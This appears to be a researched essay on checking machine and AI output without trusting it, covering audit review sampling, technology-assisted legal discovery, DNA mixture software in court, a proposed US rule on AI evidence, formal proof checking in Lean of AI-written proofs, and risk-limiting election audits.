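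Reviewers may also trust the machine too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The FRC's guidance mentions this problem in several places but gives little practical advice on it. It tells firms to teach staff strategies for avoiding the bias but doesn't describe any. Nor does it estimate how many errors reviewers miss, although it relies on review to catch what the other safeguards let through. Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology board of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), was right about the lack of practical advice in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), but wrong that the guidance covers the problem in only one paragraph.

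Clark also wanted more guidance on dealing with suppliers, since most AI in auditing comes as a feature of products that firms already use. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics, noted that smaller firms lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, said no tool would give the right output every time, and recommended building rules-based software alongside the AI to analyse data. In further guidance issued in November, the FRC warned that auditors can compromise their independence by sharing AI-generated insights with the companies they audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

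A reviewer who can't redo all the work can redo a sample. Suppose a tool reaches 1,000 conclusions about Alder's contracts and 20 are wrong. A partner who only reads them for plausibility may not catch any. If an auditor instead picks 50 at random and works each one out from the contract without seeing the tool's answer, the sample will include at least one wrong conclusion nearly two-thirds of the time. The profession's 1972 benchmark for testing a client's controls, which works out to 59 random items without a failure, would also suit this test, and the FRC could have offered it as an example.

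That works when the contract gives a definite answer. It is harder for questions such as whether Alder's customers will pay their debts, where two good auditors may disagree with each other as well as with the tool. When AI has drawn up a list of risks, the FRC suggests that the reviewer might identify the risks independently and compare the two lists. The comparison is most useful if the reviewer does this before seeing the AI's list, but that means doing the work without the tool.

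## How did courts decide to accept machine review and DNA software?

American judges usually rule on a new tool only when one side in a case objects to the other side's use of it. Such objections led them to rule on software that picks out relevant documents in lawsuits and software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. Judges accepted the document software largely because researchers had measured how badly people did the same work.

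In a civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents the other side requests, a process called discovery. Suppose a customer sues Alder, the imaginary wholesaler, and 50,000 of Alder's million emails are relevant. Alder's lawyers select 45,000 emails, of which 36,000 are relevant. Their recall, the share of the relevant emails that they found, is 36,000 out of 50,000, or 72 percent. Their precision, the share of the selected emails that are relevant, is 36,000 out of 45,000, or 80 percent.

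### The lawyers who thought they had found 75 percent

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured both figures in a real lawsuit. A company's defense lawyers had just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) in an IBM system that searched for chosen words. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers wanted at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. Each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

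Blair and Maron estimated what the searches had missed by randomly sampling parts of the remaining collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across 40 requests, precision averaged 79 percent and recall averaged 20 percent. Recall for a single request ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. The recall figures are upper limits, because the unsampled parts could have held more relevant documents.

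The lawyers saw only the documents the searches returned, about four in five of which were relevant, so they couldn't tell how many relevant documents the searches had missed. The searches missed documents mainly because nobody could guess every word people had used. In letters and memos, people often called the accident at the center of the case an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". When a lawyer searched in person on five of the requests, average recall was 15 percent, compared with 11 percent for the paralegals, a difference that could have been due to chance.

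The computer scientist Salton (1986) disputed Blair and Maron's conclusions about automatic search. Searchers can raise recall by cutting off word endings or adding synonyms and broader terms, though this usually lowers precision. But the lawyers had no reason to try harder, because they thought they had already reached their target.

### Machines against human reviewers

Blair and Maron did not test how well people would have done by reading all 350,000 pages, which many lawyers assumed was the standard to beat. The evidence on this came from the Legal Track of TREC, a series of research competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2008 the organisers redesigned one of the Legal Track's tasks to resemble a real document review more closely, according to the track's *Interactive Task Guidelines*. Four teams took part that year, and the organisers ran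 the task again in 2009.

In the 2009 task, the teams searched Enron emails for documents relevant to invented legal requests. A senior lawyer defined relevance for each request. Law students and professional reviewers then judged samples of the documents, and teams could appeal those judgments to the senior lawyer.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used the final judgments as the right answers. They compared two teams' results with what the student and professional reviewers would have achieved by reviewing the whole collection. The two teams used software but also had people read about 2 percent of the documents on average.

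| Subject of the request | Recall with software | Precision with software | Recall by hand | Precision by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid transactions | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule, FAS 140 | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Keeping or destroying documents | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling on it | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |

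The software's clearest advantage was in precision. Human reviewers had slightly better recall on football, which is easy to recognise, and clearly better recall on the accounting rule. JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case* reports that only 4 percent of the documents reviewers missed were open to argument, so differing views of relevance explain few of the misses.

The comparison still favoured the software in several ways. Grossman and Cormack chose two teams that had done well, and Cormack belonged to one of them. The human reviewers lacked the supervision and second checks that a law firm might use. Teams also decided which judgments to appeal, so mistakes that hurt a team were more likely to be corrected than mistakes that helped it. The study supports the cautious "can be" in its title but does not show that review software is generally better than people.

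The study used a senior lawyer's decisions as the standard for both the machines and the ordinary reviewers, unlike KPMG's trial of audit agents, which treated ordinary reviewers as correct.

### *Da Silva Moore*

In February 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the use of machine review software in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. His was the first published opinion to do so. The parties had agreed in principle to use the software but disagreed about the details.

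The defendant's lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 emails, and others they found by searching, as relevant or not. The software would learn from the labels and score the rest. The lawyers would then correct its choices over seven rounds, each with at least 500 documents. Finally, they would check another random sample of 2,399 from the documents the software had rejected.

Peck held that the rules of discovery do not require perfection, and he compared the software with what lawyers would otherwise do. He cited Blair and Maron on keyword searches, and Grossman and Cormack on human reviewers. The plaintiffs objected that the plan set no standard for judging whether the results were good enough. Peck thought that question should wait until there were results to examine, and the district judge upheld his ruling.

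Peck went further in 2015, writing in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that courts should not hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review. In a 2014 ruling, Nevada magistrate judge Peggy Leen had called it "far more accurate" than both. Grossman and Cormack list her ruling among those citing their study, but her description overstates what the study found. Leen still refused to let the insurer in that case switch to the software, because the insurer had already agreed to a different procedure.

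Comparing software with human reviewers makes sense when people would otherwise do the work. It prevents an opponent from rejecting software for missing a quarter of the relevant documents when people would miss more. But testing one product on Enron's emails does not show how well another will do on Alder's emails, so the sample of documents the software rejected matters more than the published study.

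### Estimating recall from the rejected documents

Suppose Alder's software selects 50,000 of the million emails, and lawyers confirm that 40,000 of them are relevant. To estimate what it missed, a lawyer reads 2,400 of the 950,000 rejected emails, chosen at random, and finds 24 relevant ones. That is 1 percent, which projects to 9,500 missed emails. Estimated recall is therefore

40,000 / (40,000 + 9,500) = 81 percent

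Chance could easily have produced a few more or fewer than 24. The 95 percent interval for the number of missed emails is about 6,100 to 14,100, so recall could be anywhere from 74 to 87 percent.

Recall can be low even when 99 percent of the rejected emails are irrelevant, a figure a lawyer might prefer to report because it sounds better. If the software had found only 5,000 relevant emails and missed the same 9,500, that figure would not change, but recall would be 34 percent. Auditors have the same problem with entries their software does not flag.

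The estimate also depends on the lawyer who reads the sample. If the lawyer wrongly marks 12 irrelevant emails as relevant, the estimated number of missed emails rises to 14,250 and estimated recall falls to 74 percent. A lawyer who wants the review to be over might instead mark relevant emails as irrelevant. It would help not to tell the lawyer which documents came from the rejected pile, a precaution Blair and Maron took.

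Human disagreement also limits how high measured recall can go. In a passage quoted by the eDiscovery Daily Blog, the TREC organisers concluded that several teams from 2008 to 2011 had reached recall "about as high as might reasonably be measured" with the methods of the time.

Courts have not set a required level of recall. The federal rules call for a reasonable search in proportion to what is at stake, and the last few thousand emails may be worth finding in a billion-dollar dispute but not in a small one. Recall also counts a routine scheduling email the same as a confession. In *Global Aerospace*, a 2012 Virginia case, the defendants themselves proposed 75 percent recall. The protocol in a 2018 antitrust case about chicken prices, which Grossman oversaw as a court-appointed expert, treated an estimate of 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review but not as proof of one,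 because the missed documents might be important.

Lawyers can now ask a generative AI model to do the review, with a prompt that describes what is relevant. The recall estimate works the same way, because it does not depend on how the software made its choices. But if the lawyers use a sample to choose the best of several prompts, they need a fresh sample for the final test. If they try five prompts on 100 relevant documents, and each has a true recall of 75 percent and makes independent errors, the best score will average about 80 percent by luck.

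Peck could be fairly lenient about the review software because it found emails that people could then read, and its output was not evidence at trial. For the same reason, he rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the software had to satisfy the rule on expert evidence. DNA software does have to satisfy that rule, because a jury hears its conclusion and can't check it.

### What DNA software reports

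A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people. Laboratories look at about 20 places in the genome where the number of repeated segments varies between people. Each person inherits one number from each parent at each place. In a mixture, people's numbers overlap, some signals are too faint to detect, and others are noise.

Human analysts were an unreliable benchmark. In a 2013 NIST study, 108 laboratories interpreted the same DNA mixtures. In the hardest case, 74 of them included a person whose DNA was not in the mixture.

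Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the sample:

LR = chance of these signals if the suspect contributed / chance of these signals if an unrelated person did instead

Suppose the gun's owner and one other person left DNA on it. At one place in the genome, the laboratory detects the numbers 12, 14, 16 and 18. The owner has 12 and 14, so the other person must have 16 and 18, as the suspect does. If 16 makes up 10 percent of the copies in the population and 18 makes up 5 percent, the chance that an unrelated person has this pair is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.01, or 100.

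Now suppose the 18 is so faint that it may be noise. The other person might then have two copies of 16, which 1 percent of people have. If the program calculates that someone with two copies of 16 would be four times as likely to produce these signals as someone with 16 and 18, the ratio falls to 1/(0.01 + 4 × 0.01), or 20. Ratios from different places multiply, so ten places with a ratio of 20 give a combined ratio of about ten trillion.

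The ratio alone does not give the chance that the suspect touched the gun, which also depends on how many other people could have. If 10,000 others were equally likely to have touched it, a ratio of 1,000 leaves about a 9 percent chance that it was the suspect. Leslie criticised the audit risk formula on similar grounds. The ratio also cannot show how the DNA got onto the gun.

### Tested on which mixtures?

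Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a sample, but laboratories can test the program by mixing DNA from known volunteers and checking whether contributors get high ratios and other people get low ones. If the ratios are sound, no more than one in 1,000 unrelated non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher.

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called the DNA programs promising and a clear improvement on analysts' subjective methods. But it found adequate published evidence only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA and the total amount of DNA was above the method's minimum. The developers had done most of the studies, and the council wanted independent groups to test the programs on a wider range of mixtures.

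The council argued that a program has no single error rate. Software that analyzes plentiful DNA from two people almost perfectly may do badly with a trace from the fourth person in a mixture. In 2018, 31 laboratories pooled their own tests of STRmix on 2,825 mixtures from three to six people and reported good results. Their study covered a much wider range, although STRmix's developers took part in it.

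Judges were less strict than the council. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, STRmix calculated a ratio of 49 million for a man accused of possessing a gun illegally. The DNA mixture came from three people, and his supposed share was 7 percent, well below the council's 20 percent minimum. A district judge excluded the result in 2019. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2021, citing published tests, a low measured error rate and wide use among laboratories. It left the remaining doubts to be argued at trial.

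The appeals court was right that the 2016 limit reflected the evidence available that year and wasn't permanent. But the council had asked how often the program is wrong on samples like this one, and an overall error rate doesn't show that.

Three months after that ruling, NIST published a draft review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2021). It found too little publicly available data for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods were. Many laboratories had validated their programs but had published only summaries. NIST urged them to release the results for each sample, along with the number of people whose DNA was in it, the amount of DNA and each person's share of it. Outsiders could then pick out the tests that resembled a particular case.

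### Who may read the code?

Defense lawyers also wanted to examine the programs' code, which developers said was a trade secret. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a defendant access to TrueAllele's code in *People v. Chubbs*. A New Jersey appeals court granted access under a confidentiality order in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It reasoned that a judge could not assess the program properly if only the developer's side had examined the code.

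In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. A defense expert who examined the code found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, a step the laboratory had not described in its published validation. The laboratory maintained that this had little effect on results.

Reading the code and testing the program can find different faults. Someone reading the code can spot an undisclosed step that affects only unusual samples, which a validation study might never trigger. Code with no programming errors can still use a poor model of how DNA degrades, and only tests on known mixtures will expose that.

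### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers software that an expert relies on, but it does not clearly apply when a police officer with no technical knowledge runs a facial recognition program and tells the jury the result.

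In November 2024 the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence agreed to work on a rule for machine-generated evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA as an example of evidence the rule might cover. The resulting draft, Rule 707, would apply Rule 702's tests to such evidence when it is offered without an expert. In June 2025 the senior rules committee voted to publish the draft for public comment, and only the Justice Department voted against it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025).

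The committee's chair reported that, of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the draft as it stood, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A common complaint was that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that, read literally, the term included any computer printout.

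The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The side offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that indicate a low error rate.

The draft's explanatory note addresses both disputes about DNA software. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand", and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it, for example through research licences. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show through validation that the system is rarely wrong. The note doesn't set a maximum error rate.

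The Justice Department would prefer no rule. According to Furman, it considers AI evidence without an expert still a hypothetical problem and thinks judges can already demand an expert when they need one. The department also worried that a rule would affect ordinary forensic tools that combine AI with other software. The redraft does not fully remove that worry. It defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives, which also describes a lot of older software.

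Federal defenders replied that they were already seeing such evidence. Nicole Owens, a public defender in Idaho, distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, and an AI tool that infers relationships from those contents. The law professor Andrea Roth warned that a judge could currently admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without any test of reliability. This is the strongest reason for a rule, because a prosecutor who does not call an expert should not face an easier test.

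Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University would instead fill the gap by extending the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to cover what an AI told them. In his abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he argues that the existing hearsay exceptions would separate acceptable AI evidence from the rest. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program in that sense. A judge would learn more about a program from validation data than from most of the hearsay exceptions, which judges developed for human speakers.

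A separate draft, Rule 901(c), covers deepfakes, meaning recordings or documents fabricated with generative AI. Currently, a witness who recognises the people in a video can usually get it before a jury. Under the draft, once the other side had produced real evidence of fabrication, the judge could admit the video only after finding it more likely genuine than not. Only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, but that count leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes a person whom a Texas federal court indicted on an informant's fabricated recordings, though nobody has established that AI made them.

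Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* noted that the senior committee took no action on Rule 707 in June 2026. The advisory committee planned to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn, and it met in Boston on 15 October. Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive" public comment, which is true of the published version, but a redraft replaced it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. The redraft would need another round of public comment, so even if the committee revives it in 2027, it is unlikely to take effect before December 2029.

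## How did mathematicians and election officials check results without trusting software?

A jury can't check the conclusion of a DNA program, so judges have to decide whether the program is reliable. Mathematicians and election officials have largely avoided that question by checking results with a separate method that should expose a mistake whatever caused it.

### Proofs too long for referees

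The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by showing that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of well over a thousand patterns, then using a computer to rule out each one. Other mathematicians could read the written argument but could not realistically redo the computer's part by hand. A formal verification did not follow until 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

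Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson met the same difficulty with the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 percent of space. In 1998 they announced a proof that combined a long written argument with three sets of computer calculations. Twelve referees reviewed it for years until, according to Hales's *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), they "became exhausted and quit". They had found nearly everything they checked to be right and were strongly convinced of the approach, but they could not certify every computation. The proof did not appear in full until 2006.

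The journal *Annals of Mathematics* also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Its editors might not have the computer part checked line by line, but they would examine how the authors had guarded against errors, much as an auditor tests controls.

### How a proof assistant works

Hales wanted more certainty, and in 2003 he announced a project to check the whole proof with a proof assistant, software in which the user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a few basic rules.

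To prove that the square of an even number is even, the user starts from the definition that n = 2k for some whole number k. Replacing n with 2k gives n² = (2k)(2k), which the rules of multiplication let the user regroup as 2 × (2k²). This fits the definition of an even number. If the user had written n² = 2k², no rule would have justified the step and the kernel would have rejected it.

A person, a search program or an AI model can propose the steps of a proof, and none of them has to be trustworthy. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. Hales's team mainly used a proof assistant called HOL Light. Its kernel is a few hundred lines of code with ten rules of inference and three axioms, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015).

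Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, so the team calculated with ranges that are certain to contain the true value. To prove that x is greater than arctan(x) for every x between 1 and 2, for example, the computer first calculates that arctan(x) lies between 0.78 and 1.11 there. The difference could then be as low as 1 − 1.11, which is below zero, so this range is too wide to prove the inequality. If the computer splits the interval at 1.5, the difference is at least 0.01 in the lower half and 0.39 in the upper half. These two calculations prove the inequality for infinitely many values of x. The Kepler proof required more than 23,000 inequalities, some with six variables, and checking them with a more refined version of this method took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

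The team finished the project in 2014, after about 20 work-years. They corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant one, and found a bug in an original program that happened not to have affected the 1998 result. The revised proof confirmed the theorem, but Hales and colleagues did not claim that the original text was free of errors, because the team had rewritten much of the proof to make it easier to formalise.

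### Is it the right theorem?

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one people intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about the proof assistant Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless user might state this for all of Lean's "natural numbers", which include zero. Lean accepts that statement as well formed, even though it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

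Nobody could prove that version, but a statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone added a condition that no number meets, such as being both above 3 and below 2, the theorem would be true and easy to prove but would not apply to any number.

People therefore have to read the final statement and the definitions it uses. Hales's team kept theirs short by leaving out any mention of density. They proved that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that a sphere of radius r contains at most

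πr³/√18 + cr²

of the balls' centres, for every r of at least 1. The link to density takes one more step. Each ball has a volume of 4π/3 and the sphere has a volume of 4πr³/3, so N balls fill roughly N/r³ of the sphere. Dividing the formula by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and as the sphere grows, c/r shrinks to nothing and leaves π/√18, or about 74 percent.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the "enormous theorem"

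Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took about a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days. It has 13 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

Nobody needs to read most of the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to trust it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. Separate software confirmed that this statement matches the one in Mathlib, a library that human experts maintain. AI agents wrote and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A badly stated one might have been useless, but it could not have made the final theorem false, because Lean's kernel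 checks that everything follows from the axioms.

Someone still has to run the check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the code until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

The classification of finite simple groups was a harder case because its statement is much longer. Groups describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. The simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October the company Axiom Math published a formal version, which AI agents directed by its staff had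 produced in 24 days.

The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describes how they proved the theorem another way. In decades of reading, experts had reached the right conclusion about the classification but missed this faulty proof.

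Checking that Axiom proved the right theorem requires checking the definitions behind the statement. These fill about 5,600 lines and include those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

This is good evidence that no wrong definition dropped a real group from the list, because the claim that the list is complete would then be false and nobody could have proved it. It is not evidence against a definition that was too broad, since a list with extra entries can still be complete. People should read those 5,600 lines, which is manageable compared with reading 15,000 pages.

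Readers also have to check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of some 290 results with code, the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

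*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that a formal proof may give no confidence in the written proof it supposedly translates. One example is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The paper shows that the formal proof in Lean does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is right, but the mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to reuse the written argument, which nobody has checked.

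### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is itself software. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, working with AI, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The invalid proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and it also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), nanoda had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed in a newer version. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

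A second checker works like parallel simulation in an audit, and both fail when the two programs share a mistake. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reported that an AI search had found several more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes in a published proof, so Paulson's point about the historical record stands, but the search shows that a second checker can help.

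Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Since October, users have been able to recheck a proof with four checkers besides the official kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, as the first Lean checker written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner also made a version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

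Users also need to check a proof's axioms, the assumptions it takes for granted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a fake proof only a few lines long. It relied on a bug that made two ways of running the same Lean code give different answers. Lean displayed its usual marks of approval, but its list of the proof's axioms included an extra one, which in effect assumed that the compiler is right. Anthropic's proof of the same theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

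### Why STOC still wants authors to understand

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof removes doubt about a theorem that experts already believed.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has written rules for its 2027 meeting in response to AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. People who do this probably could not answer questions about their result or suggest where to go next, which matters because researchers attend the conference to learn from one another. The organisers also feared receiving too many papers to discuss properly. The previous two meetings had about 800 submissions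 each, and STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665.

STOC requires human authors, limits each to five papers, and asks for proofs complete enough for others to verify. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk about the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

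The talk is a fairly weak test of understanding. Authors may use AI to organise it, so a determined author could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and reviewers don't have to watch it. Understanding would be harder to fake in ten minutes of live questions, but doing this for 1,665 papers would take more than 270 hours. The conference treats the talk as an experiment, and it is at least right to judge whether a proof is correct separately from whether its authors can explain it.

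### Software independence

Election officials usually rely on machines to count votes, but nobody can prove in practice that every machine ran the right program on election day. In 2006 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST proposed getting around this problem with what they called software-independent voting systems, in which an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome.

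Software independence allows the software to be wrong, as long as someone could find out. If voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, a faulty scanner may report the wrong winner, but people can count the paper by hand. If voters use a touchscreen that keeps no paper record, a recount only reads the same memory again. The federal guidelines for voting machines, which states may choose to follow, have called for software independence since 2021.

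Errors in a machine count can be found only if somebody checks the paper ballots, and counting them all by hand is slow. The statistician Philip Stark developed the risk-limiting audit, in which people check a random sample of the ballots and continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong outcome stand. With a 5 percent limit, an audit of a wrong outcome has at least a 95 percent chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects it. The limit does not mean that a winner who passes the audit has a 5 percent chance of having lost, which is the confusion Leslie found in the audit risk formula.

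### A risk-limiting audit step by step

In an election with 100,000 paper ballots, the machines might report 55,000 votes for Ruiz and 45,000 for Cole. Officials first have to establish that the paper is complete. They check the seals on the containers, compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, and list how many ballots each container holds. They set the risk limit, here 5 percent, before seeing any of the sample. Then they roll dice in public to start a random number generator, so nobody can know in advance which ballots will be in the sample.

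In the simplest version, called ballot polling, people draw one ballot at a time, read it by eye, and put it back before drawing the next. They keep a score that starts at 1. Each vote for Ruiz multiplies the score by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and each vote for Cole multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The score is how many times more likely the sample is under the reported result than under a tie. The audit can stop when the score reaches 20.

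If the election was really a tie, the two multipliers average to 1, so the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, as with the imaginary bets of Shekhar and colleagues. The chance is smaller if Cole won.

If the first 600 ballots include 330 for Ruiz and 270 for Cole, the score is 1.1^330 × 0.9^270, or about 20.2, and the audit stops. With a 300 to 300 split, the score would be about 0.05, and officials would draw more ballots. If the score stayed low, they would eventually count every ballot by hand.

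Ballot-polling audits need far larger samples when elections are close. They take about 600 ballots on average when the true split is 55 to 45, and about 15,000 when it is 51 to 49.

A comparison audit is more efficient, but it needs equipment that records how it read each ballot and lets officials find the matching piece of paper, so that people can compare the two. Recording one Cole vote as a Ruiz vote moves the margin by two, so if Ruiz, who leads by 10,000, did not really win, at least 5,000 of the 100,000 records must be wrong. Because that is 5 percent of the ballots, 59 random ballots without a discrepancy are enough, the same number as in the auditors' 1972 benchmark for testing controls. For the 51 to 49 election, the number is 299. In practice officials start with slightly more to allow for an occasional discrepancy.

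Audit standards leave the tolerable error to the auditor's judgement, but in an election it depends on the margin, since an error matters if it changes the winner. The margin therefore determines how much checking people do. California, by contrast, has long required its counties to recount a fixed 1 percent of precincts by hand, which may be more than enough in a landslide and far too little in a close race.

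### How the states adopted it

Marin County, California, held the first risk-limiting audit in 2008. In 2009, Colorado passed a law requiring these audits but postponed the deadline while counties replaced their equipment. In November 2017, it became the first state to run them statewide. Rhode Island, Virginia, Georgia and Nevada followed with their own laws, and other states ran pilots or made the audits optional.

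In 2020, Georgia officials chose to audit the presidential race, in which about 0.3 percentage points separated the candidates. A margin that small would have required a very large sample, so they counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand. The count confirmed that Joe Biden had won. It also turned up several thousand ballots that four counties had left out of their totals, mostly through human error.

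Stark objected that the paper ballots themselves might be unreliable. Most Georgians who vote in person use a touchscreen that prints their ballot, and a faulty or hacked machine could print the wrong name. In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan held a mock election in which the machines altered every printed ballot. Only 6.6 percent of unprompted voters reported the error to a poll worker. At that rate, if machines changed 1,000 votes in a real election, officials would receive about 66 complaints, which they couldn't easily tell apart from voters' own mistakes. An audit of the altered paper would then confirm the wrong winner, however many ballots people examined, just as forged confirmations misled McKesson's auditors.

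### What each check depends on

A proof assistant needs a precise statement of the theorem, and a risk-limiting audit needs a trustworthy paper record. Anyone with a large enough computer can recheck a formal proof years later, no matter who kept the file. Election officials have to guard ballots from the moment voters cast them, because nobody can recreate them. An election result is simpler to state than a theorem, for example "Ruiz got more votes than Cole."

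A proof assistant needs a precise statement to check. It cannot determine whether a theorem is important or whether an author understands it, so STOC leaves those questions to its reviewers.

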